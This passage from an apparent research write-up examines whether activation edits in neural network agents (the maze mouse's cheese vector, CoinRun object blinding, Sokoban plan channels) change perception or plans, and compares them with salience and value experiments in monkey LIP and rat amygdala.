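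Finally, an agent may start to follow the edit and then return to its task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while strengthening a feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to answer the probability question in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better answer, even though the edit was still active.

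Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8 percent of its responses, and the other four models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the 7,892 responses without an edit contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose to 14.8 percent with an added instruction to stop and return to the topic if it drifted. These figures include only restarts that the model announced, so unannounced recoveries could be more common.

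The model can restart its answer just from reading off-topic text, without detecting the edit itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unedited copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the edited model did in a matched comparison.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With the edit still active, continuations scored 8.7 on average with no earlier text and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of matched length. Text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Something about the correction helped beyond supplying relevant text, but the experiment does not show what.

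Such recoveries are probably too rare to explain an edit that never works in a new task, at least in these models. But they could lower an attraction score if an agent starts toward the edited location and then turns back. Recording the first move at the fork as well as the final destination would reveal these reversals.

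## Whether a spatially local edit is an edit to perception

Changing one cell of channel 55 can send the maze mouse to one part of the maze. The channel keeps the layout of the picture, so the edit may change what the mouse in effect sees at that place. But the network could also arrange other things by place, such as its plans, and the edit could be changing one of those instead. Locality alone therefore doesn't establish the perceptual reading, and we still need tests that swap objects, move the target or change the task.

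### Why a feature map keeps the layout of the picture

Researchers call the small set of weights in a convolutional layer a filter. In one dimension, a filter with weights a, b and c turns an input x into the output

y(i) = a·x(i − 1) + b·x(i) + c·x(i + 1)

The filter's weights are the same at every position, so if the input moves s positions to the right, the output does too. This property is called translation equivariance. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1) turns the row 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 into 0 1 2 1 0 0 0. If the 1 in the input moves two places to the right, the output becomes 0 0 0 1 2 1 0.

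Each output value depends on a limited part of the picture, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow with depth because each layer combines values that already draw on several pixels. Halfway through the mouse's network, a cheese in the middle of the picture can affect about 10 by 10 of the 16 by 16 cells in a channel. The architecture would have allowed channel 55 to respond several cells away from the cheese, so its peak over the cheese is partly something the network learned.

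Cells also don't match squares exactly, since each cell covers about 1.6 squares. Moving the cheese by n squares should move its peak by 0.64n cells, which is never a whole number for moves of 1 to 24 squares, so the map follows the cheese only approximately.

Equivariance also fails at the edges, where the filter extends beyond the picture and most networks fill the gap with zeros. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found that common image networks encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position, even though their filters are local. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that padding with zeros supplies more of this information than padding with reflected, repeated or wrapped-around pixels.

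The mouse needs information about absolute position to head for the top right corner. This could come from the padding or from the network's final layers, which have separate weights for each cell.

The same channel can respond to different things in different places. CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, paints the agent's speed as a shade of grey in the top left of the picture. *Understanding RL Vision* shows a feature that responds to coins on the right of the screen and to the speed marker in the top left. Raising that feature's value in the top left might change the speed the agent represents without making the agent represent a coin there.

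### The cheese vector as hidden cheese

Much of the evidence for the perceptual reading comes from the cheese vector. Mini and colleagues computed it by running the network twice with the mouse on its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without:

v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

At every later step, the researchers replaced A with A + αv, where A is all 32,768 activations in the layer that contains channel 55. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector v, and +1 adds it.

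On the starting square, the result of subtracting is a matter of algebra:

A(cheese, start) − v = A(no cheese, start)

The rest of the network then receives exactly the input it would get from a maze without cheese, so the mouse must act as if there were no cheese. The experiment becomes informative once the mouse moves, because the network's activations change while v stays fixed.

Mini and colleagues tested the vector in 100 mazes, at the fork where the mouse chooses between the cheese and the top right corner. Subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese. Adding it had no comparable effect, which fits Grietzer's suggestion that the mouse already sees the cheese clearly.

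The researchers also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the picture. The mouse behaved the same way in both cases in the mazes generated from random seeds 0 and 12, but not in the maze from seed 7. They concluded that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

The vector's effect also depended on where the cheese was. The vector from seed 0 worked in seed 795, which had different walls but the cheese in the same place, and did nothing in seed 3. In general, a vector carried over only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Two squares correspond to 1.28 cells, so the subtracted pattern would still partly overlap the pattern that the real cheese produces.

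The vector carried over only between mazes with cheese in similar places. This counts against a general loss of interest in cheese, which should have affected the mouse wherever the cheese was. However, a vector that cancelled the pull toward one place would produce the same pattern.

A result from another network suggests that the vector can do more than hide cheese. Turner, who supervised the maze project, tried the method on networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller regions. It worked in nearly all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese. But in one trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 14 by 14 squares, subtracting the vector made the mouse weakly avoid the cheese, whereas hiding the cheese should have made it indifferent. Turner suggested that a smaller subtraction might work better there, which would make sense if the full vector turned attraction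 into slight avoidance.

The resampling experiment described earlier, which swapped in activations from another maze, gives more support to the perceptual reading. The swap changed the mouse's choice at the fork far more often when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze.

Mini and colleagues also ran a broader version in 30 mazes. This time they averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square, and they compared the cheese-tracking channels with eleven others chosen at random:

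| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The averages are small because most squares have only one sensible move. The location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the perceptual reading predicts. But about 70 percent of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Part of that remaining effect may come from the method, which took each channel's values from a different maze and so combined information about eleven sets of walls. The channels may also carry information about something other than cheese.

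The mouse's ordinary choices suggest that visual closeness matters to it. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. An efficient planner would consider only the walking distance, but the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was shorter, even after the researchers took walking distance into account.

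This evidence is fairly weak, because the two distances from the fork were correlated at 0.89. Leaving out the straight-line distance reduced accuracy only to 81.7 percent. The evidence also concerns what triggers the pursuit of cheese rather than what an edit changes.

### The top-right vector

Turner also made a vector that draws the mouse to the top right corner. To compute it, Turner opened a corridor so that the highest reachable square on the right was nearer the corner of the picture, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. The mouse was on its starting square in both mazes, and the cheese was in the same place.

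In seed 0, the unedited mouse often stopped in a dead end below the corner. Adding the vector sent it all the way up. The same vector sent the mouse to the corner in seed 2, which has different walls. In seed 28, it pushed the mouse up and then right, but not quite to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right and the vector raises this priority.

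The cheese vector works only for cheese in one area, whereas the top-right vector often works in new mazes. Two vectors that were both tied to places in the picture would show the same contrast, because the cheese is in a different place in each maze, while the top right corner is in the same place in every maze of the same size. The contrast is therefore not enough to conclude that the first vector changes perception and the second changes motivation.

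Turner reports a case that supports this explanation. A vector from seed 1, a 3 by 3 maze, drew the mouse to the centre of a larger maze. Padding surrounds small mazes, so the top right corner of a 3 by 3 maze is near the middle of the picture. The vector probably marked that position rather than corners in general.

The top-right vector also weakens the argument from one-way effects. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, just as adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Turner could not explain either failure. If both vectors work in only one direction, a one-way effect can't be a distinctive sign that one of them acts on perception.

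The fact that the vector came from a change to the picture also doesn't show that the edit is to perception. On the starting square, adding the top-right vector in its own maze gives exactly the activations that the open corridor would produce, whether later layers use them to represent a corridor, set a priority or plan a route.

### Blinding an agent to one kind of object

An edit can also affect the detection of an object without being local. The CoinRun agent must avoid buzzsaws, which stay still, and enemies, which move left and right. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the researchers found directions in the activations that corresponded to particular objects. A direction here is a combination of channels, which they wrote as a vector v. To blind the agent to an object, they used the matrix

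P = I − vvᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the activations at a position by P removes the part that points along v and leaves the rest. The researchers built P into the next layer's weights, so this was strictly a weight edit. But W(Pa) = (WP)a for any weights W and activations a, so it had the same effect as removing v from that layer's input at every position. The network has no connections that bypass the layer.

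They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were specific to their objects. Failures from enemies moving right also rose in the third row, perhaps because enemies can change direction after the agent fails to detect them.

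The last row shows what happens when the agent can't see buzzsaws. The edit increased buzzsaw failures by about 39 percent as much as invisibility did. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 percent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The agent must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws, much as the mouse seems to have ways to find cheese outside its eleven channels.

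The edit changed how the network processed one kind of object across the whole screen, but a local edit may be unrelated to objects.

### Plans that also keep their place

The Sokoban agent represents its plans square by square. The probes described earlier predict the agent's own steps. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Probes given the board itself did far worse, so the network had computed much of this information about the future.

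Each probe has a vector for each possible answer: up, down, left, right or never. To change the plan at a square, the researchers added one of these vectors, w, to the 32 activations there:

g′ = g + w

They tested this on levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of levels, the routes were for the agent itself. In the other, they were for a box. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, along with those for random vectors of similar size:

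| Layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes did surprisingly well, and their success varied greatly between sets. The real vectors' advantage on box routes in layer 1 is therefore less convincing than the results for the agent's own route. The edits for the agent's route worked well in every layer, and the plans the probes decoded from the network changed to match.

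The agent never steps onto walls, so the vector for "never" could partly mean "there is a wall here", and the edit to the short route might have made the agent see an obstacle. This perceptual reading is harder to defend for the direction vectors, because nothing on the board looks like an instruction to enter a square from the left. The main results combine both kinds of vector, so using only direction vectors would be a cleaner test of whether a plan edit can work without a false obstacle.

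Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how such plans form in a closely related Sokoban network. Of the 96 channels in its memory, they classed 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later go right. Eight other channels mainly mark the current locations of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent. The same layers therefore contain both maps of objects and maps of plans.

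A plan spreads across the path channels as follows:

1. Filters that receive the picture activate path channels near boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these values back along the path, which erases a route that leads to a dead end and lets another take its place.
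4. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The network runs its three layers three times for each move, so once the direction vector starts a path, the extension filters can lengthen it by several squares before the agent acts. This explains how editing a few squares could change a whole route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they erased the 37 other channels instead, and by 41.3 percent when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random.

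They also showed that these channels represent more than the current board. The positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor predicted the channels' activations poorly, with correlations below 20 percent. When they added the agent's and boxes' future moves as predictors, the correlation rose to 66.4 percent for the channels that track box movements.

In another experiment, they wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory. One route was 13 squares long and the other was 7, but both were two squares from completion. The network completed both and chose the longer route. When they left three squares unfinished on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The agent saw the same board each time, so the change in the stored plan explains the change in behaviour.

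These experiments show that a spatially local edit is not necessarily an edit to perception. Editing a square's cell can change either what the network represents as being there or its plan for that square. The same doubt applies to the Heist agent, where clamping a region kept the agent out but may have changed whether it treated the region as finished.

The location of a local edit also needs checking. Many channels in the Sokoban network represent the board shifted by one or two squares, and the shift differs between channels. Editing the cell directly over a square might therefore change the plan for a neighbouring square.

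### When later layers lose the place

A network eventually has to turn its map into a single action, and the layers that do this may not keep the map's layout. In the Sokoban network, four channels, one for each direction, mark the agent's next move at its current square. Four more channels then spread this signal over the whole board. Editing these four changed the agent's next move to a chosen alternative in 99.7 percent of cases, but a high value in them at a distant square does not mean the agent will go there.

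The maze mouse's network has something similar. One analysis compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. The activations in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer add up to about 37 in the first maze and about 2 in the second. High values occur only around the mouse, wherever the cheese is. The channel seems to encode that the mouse should go up, but not its destination.

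When the cheese is in the region where it lay during training and the total is above 30, the way to the cheese is almost always up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in about 95 percent of mazes with a total above 30, but this often takes it to the corner and away from the cheese.

Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. When the channel's total was above 30, the mouse went right at 98 percent of forks, whether or not the cheese was in its training region. Going right led to the cheese in 98 percent of mazes when the cheese was in that region, but in only 33 percent when it was not.

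Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects the mouse's movements. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is often a mistake, the mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of runs, up from 40 percent.

Testing an edit to this channel in only one maze could easily mislead a researcher. If the target were above the mouse, strengthening the channel might send the mouse there, which would look like a new goal or a false belief about that place. In another maze, the same edit would probably send the mouse up a different corridor. Repeating the edit with the mouse in different positions would show whether the channel signals a direction or a place. A direction signal should produce the same move each time, while a place signal should produce moves that depend on where the mouse starts.

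A layer that has lost its spatial layout may still represent where things are. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that image networks can retain information about absolute position even after they reduce each map to a single number, because the pattern of values across channels encodes it. An edit could therefore change a represented location without changing any particular cell of a map.

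### Evidence that would favour perception

If an edit changes what the agent in effect sees, some change to the picture should have the same effect. For the channel 55 edit, the obvious candidate is a second cheese at the edited location. A researcher could compare the edited mouse in the original picture with the unedited mouse in the altered one:

D = the average over all free squares of ½ Σ |p_edit(a) − p_picture(a)|

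The sum runs over the five actions a, and the p's are their probabilities in the two cases. D is zero if the mouse behaves identically in both cases. To judge the size of D, the researcher should compare it with how much the altered picture changes the unedited mouse's behavior. If that change is 0.20 and D is 0.02, the altered picture accounts for most of the edit's effect.

Forks should be averaged separately, because in corridors the mouse would usually make the same move anyway. The averages for the cheese and top-right vectors should exclude the starting square, because the match there is guaranteed.

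*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts adding a straight vector with moving along the curved set of activations that a model normally produces. Adding a vector can move the activations off this set, and then no ordinary picture would produce them. Activations that stay within the set are more likely to match those from a picture, but they might still represent a plan.

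Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show whether the edit changed what the agent perceives or how it responds. A mouse that detects the cheese but isn't attracted to it would behave like a mouse in an empty maze, and a CoinRun agent that detects buzzsaws but no longer avoids them would run into them as if they were invisible. To separate these cases, a researcher could train a readout on the later layers of the unedited network to detect and locate the cheese, then use it while subtracting the cheese vector. The readout should still locate the cheese if the subtraction removes only the attraction, but should detect none if the subtraction hides the cheese.

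An edit near the start of a network is more likely to affect perception, because the network has had fewer layers to turn the picture into a plan. Linsefors's suggestion of subtracting the cheese vector at successive layers would test this, and D could show the layer at which the subtraction stops matching the effect of hiding the cheese. But an edit's early position doesn't prove that it affects perception. Bush and colleagues could change the agent's route by editing the first layer of the Sokoban network, because that layer also receives the results of earlier rounds of planning.

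It is more useful to know whether information about the goal can reach the edited activations. In MolmoAct2, information from the instruction can't reach the image tokens, so editing those tokens can't directly change a record of what the user requested. An edit to the maze mouse's activations might directly change information about its goals, because those goals are in its weights, which could begin to mark places as worth visiting at any layer.

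Finally, a perceptual state should depend on how an object looks, and a plan should depend on what the agent can do about it. Changing the object's colour alone is not decisive, because an agent may value objects by their colour, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. A better subject would be an agent trained with two objects that look different but earn the same reward, and with an input that tells it whether to collect them. A researcher could then change one thing at a time and record which activations respond:

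| Change | Activations that represent appearance | Activations that represent value | Activations that represent a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the object with the equally rewarding one | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Tell the agent not to collect either object | Stay the same | Change | Change |
| Block the usual route but leave a longer one open | Stay the same | Change little | Change |

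The third change would be easy to try in Sokoban. Adding a wall on the route to a target should leave the target channels mostly unchanged at the target's square, but the path channels should switch to the longer route.

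## Edits to salience and value in animal brains

Neuroscientists have long tried to separate salience from value in animals, whose brains they can record from, silence or stimulate. A neuron that fires more for a bigger reward may encode how good the reward is, or it may do so because a bigger reward attracts more attention. Experiments with rewards alone can't separate these explanations, so researchers add penalties. A large penalty is worse than a small one but matters more, so a value signal should fall as the penalty grows, while a salience signal should rise.

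*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual design, which has rewarding, neutral and unpleasant trials. Neurons that encode value should fire most for the reward and least for the penalty. Neurons that encode salience should fire more for both the reward and the penalty than for the neutral outcome. This resembles an object swap with cheese, a neutral block and a hazard, except that the researchers often only record activity rather than change it.

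### The dispute over area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a small region toward the back of the monkey brain that helps direct attention and eye movements. Each of its neurons responds mainly to one part of the visual scene, called its response field. Several groups found that these neurons fire more when looking toward the response field will earn a larger reward. In 2010, Rorie, Gao and colleagues found the same effect even when the monkeys could choose correctly without considering the reward. Many researchers concluded that LIP represents the value of possible eye movements and uses it to choose between them.

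Leathers and Olson challenged this view in 2012, in work that Leathers (2015), in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*, describes in full. Each trial of their experiment went as follows:

1. The monkey looked at the centre of a screen while two pictures appeared for half a second, one on each side.
2. Each picture predicted a large reward, a small reward, a small penalty or a large penalty.
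3. After a delay of about a second, the monkey looked toward one of the two places and received the outcome that the picture there had predicted.

The rewards were water. The penalty was having to keep looking at a small flashing picture, which lasted one or eight seconds for one monkey and 0.4 or 3.2 seconds for the other. Both monkeys understood the pictures well, choosing a reward over a penalty more than 99 percent of the time.

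The researchers recorded 67 neurons and analyzed their firing in the first quarter of a second after the pictures appeared. On average, the neurons fired 21 percent more when the picture in the response field predicted a large reward than when it predicted a small one, and 31 percent more for a large penalty than for a small one. When both pictures predicted penalties, the monkey chose the smaller penalty and looked away from the other picture, yet the neurons fired more when the large-penalty picture was in their response field. This early firing therefore can't represent the value of looking at the picture in the response field.

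The pictures that meant a large penalty to one monkey meant a small reward to the other, so their appearance doesn't explain the result. A general increase in alertness doesn't explain it either, because the picture on the side opposite the response field had only a weak and inconsistent effect. This matters because a response to both outcomes doesn't by itself prove salience. Roesch and Olson had earlier found neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, that fired more for both large rewards and large penalties. As Bissonette and colleagues explain, they attributed that firing to stronger motivation to act.

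The evidence is weaker for individual neurons. About 40 percent responded significantly to the size of the reward, and a similar share responded to the size of the penalty. Neurons more sensitive to one tended to be more sensitive to the other, but this correlation came mostly from one of the two monkeys.

Leathers also used the task to record from the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and learning. Neurons there fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as a value signal should. The task can therefore reveal value signals, although the title of an earlier conference abstract by Leathers and Olson described the amygdala's penalty signals as "weak and inconsistent".

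Newsome and colleagues objected in 2013 that the LIP neurons Leathers and Olson recorded had behaved unusually later in the trial. In earlier studies, LIP neurons often kept firing during the delay before the eye movement, and fired more when the reward was larger. Leathers and Olson did not reproduce this pattern. They might have recorded from the wrong neurons, or their task might not have engaged the neurons that represent value.

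Leathers and Olson replied that their design explained the weak delay activity. Their pictures disappeared before the delay, whereas most earlier studies kept the targets on the screen. They had also placed the pictures to the left and right instead of at the centre of each neuron's response field. Their neurons still showed the early response to reward that others had taken as evidence of value. The neurons that best signalled the direction of the coming eye movement also tended to respond more strongly to large penalties. Three neurons had all the late activity that the critics expected, and these too fired more for the large-penalty picture.

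Three neurons are not many, but the correlation covers the whole sample, so the reply seems convincing about the early part of the trial. If the early firing doesn't track value while a monkey is making value-based choices, monkeys can't generally be using that firing to make them. The reply does not show that LIP never represents value, and Bissonette and colleagues concluded that researchers still had to find out when LIP encodes value and when it encodes salience.

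A later study rules out the simplest kind of salience. In *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice*, Wu, Chen and Cai (2022) let monkeys choose between two groups of squares. The number of squares in the chosen group determined how much water the monkey received. The squares' brightness varied independently of the reward and hardly affected the choices.

Of 308 neurons, 76 changed their firing with the direction of the eye movement. Of these 76, 31 responded to the amount of water on their preferred side, and 30 of those fired more for larger amounts. Only 14 responded to brightness, with seven firing more for brighter squares and seven for dimmer ones. When the number of squares no longer affected the reward, only eight neurons still responded to that number. LIP activity therefore did not simply reflect how visually striking the squares were. But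 the study had no penalties, so the neurons could have been responding either to value or to salience the squares had acquired through reward.

### Changing the movement that reports the choice

Silencing a brain area gives more direct evidence about what the area does. If LIP holds a general map of salient places, silencing it should bias an animal's choices whether the animal reports them with its eyes or its hands. If LIP specifically helps to choose eye movements, only choices reported with the eyes should change. Comparing the two is an effector test, where the effector is the body part that carries out the choice.

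Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, ran the test on two monkeys. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into LIP on one side of the brain. Each side of LIP mainly represents the opposite half of the scene. Two targets with equal rewards appeared briefly, one on each side, and after a delay the monkey chose one. It chose by looking in some blocks of trials, and in others by moving a joystick while keeping its eyes on the centre of the screen.

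In 13 sessions with the drug and 24 without, choices of the target opposite the silenced side fell by 23 to 36 percent when the monkeys chose with their eyes, but by only 11 to 12 percent when they used a joystick. The monkeys' usual preference for that side reversed with eye movements and only weakened with the joystick. The difference between eye and joystick choices was statistically significant in each monkey, though not by much (p = 0.04 and 0.035).

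The drug did not simply make the monkeys unable to see or reach one side. When there was only one target, they looked at it about as accurately as before. One monkey became worse at using the joystick, but in both directions, and more so toward the side that the drug should have affected less. The joystick task was harder because it required keeping the eyes still, but this probably doesn't explain the drug's smaller effect on joystick choices, since greater difficulty should have made that effect larger.

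The smaller effect on joystick choices has at least two possible explanations. LIP may contribute to attention in general, or silencing it may disturb a neighbouring area that plans reaches, because the two areas exchange information. In an earlier experiment by Kubanek and colleagues, silencing LIP affected only choices made with the eyes. Their monkeys reported which of two targets had appeared first, so the different task may explain the different result.

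The effector test does not fully settle whether LIP encodes value or salience. A signal for an object's value should also influence every way of choosing it, so a general effect would not have shown that LIP encodes salience. The mostly eye-specific effect suggests that LIP contributes to choosing where to look. This fits Leathers and Olson's result if LIP marks places worth looking at, including those that signal something bad.

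The same test would work on a robot with two arms. An edit that makes a place prominent should draw whichever arm the task requires, while an edit to one arm's movement plan should affect only that arm. As with LIP, the result might fall in between, so the size of the effect on each arm is more informative than whether there is an effect.

LIP neurons appear to accumulate evidence when monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, but Christopoulos and colleagues cite a study in which silencing LIP had no effect on these judgments. Activity that tracks a decision may therefore play no part in making it. This is a reason to test what a probe finds in an artificial network by editing the activations.

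### Stimulating the amygdala in rats

The closest animal equivalent of an attracting edit comes from the central nucleus of the amygdala. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make neurons there produce a light-sensitive protein, so that laser light from an optical fibre could make them fire. Control rats also received the laser light, but their neurons did not respond to it.

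In one experiment, rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar or another for an injection of cocaine. The laser came on with the sugar for some rats and with the cocaine for others. By the fourth day, the stimulated rats chose the option paired with the laser 87 percent of the time, whichever it was, compared with 49 percent for the control rats. When only one option was available, the stimulated rats took about 3 seconds to go for the paired one and 97 seconds for the other.

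The researchers then gave other rats a metal rod that delivered electric shocks. The laser came on whenever a rat was within 2 centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched it once or twice, then stayed away or tried to bury it under their bedding. Stimulated rats touched it about five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They also sniffed and chewed it, for an average of 81 seconds in the 20-minute session on the third day.

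In Warlow and colleagues' experiment, the stimulated rats still flinched at each shock, so pain relief is unlikely to be the main explanation for their attraction to the shock rod. The laser may have dulled the pain in some rats' mouths, however. It did not simply trigger chewing either, since pairing it with a wooden block, or with a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks, did not make the rats more attracted to the object.

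In another experiment, the rats heard a tone before an unavoidable shock through the floor. Here the stimulation had the opposite effect. On a later day without shocks, the rats froze for longer at the tone when the laser was on than when it was off. They also avoided a smell they associated with the shocks, even with the laser off.

The results do not fit either of the two simple kinds of salience edit:

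| Paired with the laser | Prediction of gain | Prediction of added attraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar or cocaine | More pursuit | More pursuit | More pursuit |
| Wooden block or harmless rod | No change | More approach | No change |
| Shock rod | More avoidance | More approach | More approach |
| Tone before an unavoidable shock | More fear | Less fear | More fear |

A change in gain would explain every result except the attraction to the shock rod. A belief that something good was there would explain that attraction, but it should also have made the harmless rod attractive. A goal edit for sugar would not explain why other rats pursued cocaine.

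Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation strengthens the motivational importance of something that already matters to the rat, while the situation determines whether the rat approaches or fears it. In the maze example, if a hazard had a drive of −2, the edit would double the drive's magnitude to 4, and the context would determine whether it became +4 or −4. A neutral block's drive would stay at 0.

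The rod shocks came from one place, and the rat could avoid them by staying away. The floor shocks were stronger, came from no particular place and could not be avoided. These conditions all changed together, so the experiments do not show which of them reversed the effect.

This is a problem for an object swap, because a researcher who tested a hazard in only one situation could conclude either that the edit attracts the agent to everything important or that it strengthens existing reactions. The hazard should therefore appear in at least two forms, one the agent can avoid and one it can't.

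### Incentive salience

Warlow and colleagues explain the attraction to the rod by incentive salience, a property the brain gives to rewards and the cues associated with them. Incentive salience draws the animal's attention to these things and makes the animal want them, so it approaches them and works to get them. Wanting in this sense is separate from liking, the pleasure an animal gets from a reward. An earlier study found that stimulating the same area made rats pursue sugar more but did not increase the facial reactions that indicate they enjoy the taste.

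The rats' behaviour had several features of incentive salience. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the shock rod, the stimulated rats climbed over it about five times in a session. They also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod, and did so over three times as often as for a sound from their home cage. But they hovered over the rod, and sometimes seemed to hold a paw back before touching it, rather than throwing themselves at it as if they wanted the shocks. The researchers conclude that wanting something that hurts may be different from wanting to be hurt.

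An edit described as a salience edit may therefore also change motivation. In LIP, a picture could be salient while the monkey looked away from it. In the amygdala experiments, the rod's salience seems to have been a kind of wanting. It was also tied to an object, whereas the salience edits defined earlier affect a place or feature regardless of which object is there. If an edit makes an object more prominent, the next question is whether the agent will also work to reach it, for example by taking a longer route.

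The stimulation became linked to one object partly because the laser switched on only near the rod or with the chosen reward. Moving the rod would also have moved the stimulation, so a rat that followed the rod would not have passed the relocation test, which requires the edit to stay fixed. A comparable edit to an artificial agent would be active only when the agent was near a particular object. Rats also learn during the stimulation, so their attraction can build up over several sessions. This has no direct equivalent in a network with fixed weights, which does not learn while it is being steered.

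But learning alone did not maintain the attraction. When the researchers left the laser off for a day, seven of eight rats approached and touched the rod less than half as often as the day before, and the stimulated rats began trying to bury it.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed this and identified neurons that can produce the effect. When they stimulated only neurons with the D1 receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, rats received about 14 shocks a session, the same as when the laser stimulated all kinds of neurons in the area. Control rats received fewer than two. Stimulating neurons with the D2 dopamine receptor, or neurons that release a stress-related messenger called CRF, produced no attraction, though these groups had only four and eight rats.

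With the laser off, the D1 rats' contacts with the rod fell to under 15 percent of their earlier level, then rose again the next day when the laser came back on. This is strong evidence that the attraction depended mainly on stimulation at the time.

### Whether the stimulation attracts by itself

Stimulation can have some effect with neutral objects. Warlow and colleagues let rats turn on the laser by touching an empty metal spout, and 7 of 29 rats did this often. But if the laser were a reward in itself, far more of them should have kept touching the spout.

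In Nguyen and Berridge's experiments, however, about 60 percent of the rats with D1 or general stimulation worked for the laser alone. These rats touched the shock rod slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rats that never worked for the laser were still strongly attracted to the rod, so the laser's appeal can't fully explain the attraction.

Fraser, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*, found an even clearer effect without a reward. Their rats licked an empty bottle to turn on the laser, and then, in a new box, learned to poke their noses into a hole to turn it on. Gain alone would not make a neutral object attractive, so these results suggest that the stimulation can add some attraction of its own, or that the rats learned to repeat whatever turned it on.

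Fraser and colleagues mainly studied how rats choose between drinks. The laser came on when a rat licked one of two bottles. If both held the same drink, the rats drank more from the bottle paired with the laser. If the drinks differed, the effect depended on what the rats already preferred:

| Drink paired with the laser | Other drink | Effect of the stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Bitter alcohol | Rats drank more of the alcohol |
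| Bitter alcohol | Alcohol | Rats drank more of the bitter alcohol |
| Maltodextrin, a sweet carbohydrate | Sugar | Preference reversed in favour of maltodextrin |
| Alcohol | Sugar | No reliable increase in alcohol drunk |
| Bitter alcohol | Sugar | No effect on the amount drunk |

Stimulation thus overcame a mild preference but not the strong preference for sugar over alcohol. When sugar was available, stimulation made the rats start drinking alcohol more often, but they did not drink reliably more in total. The researchers propose that the central amygdala directs motivation toward the best available option.

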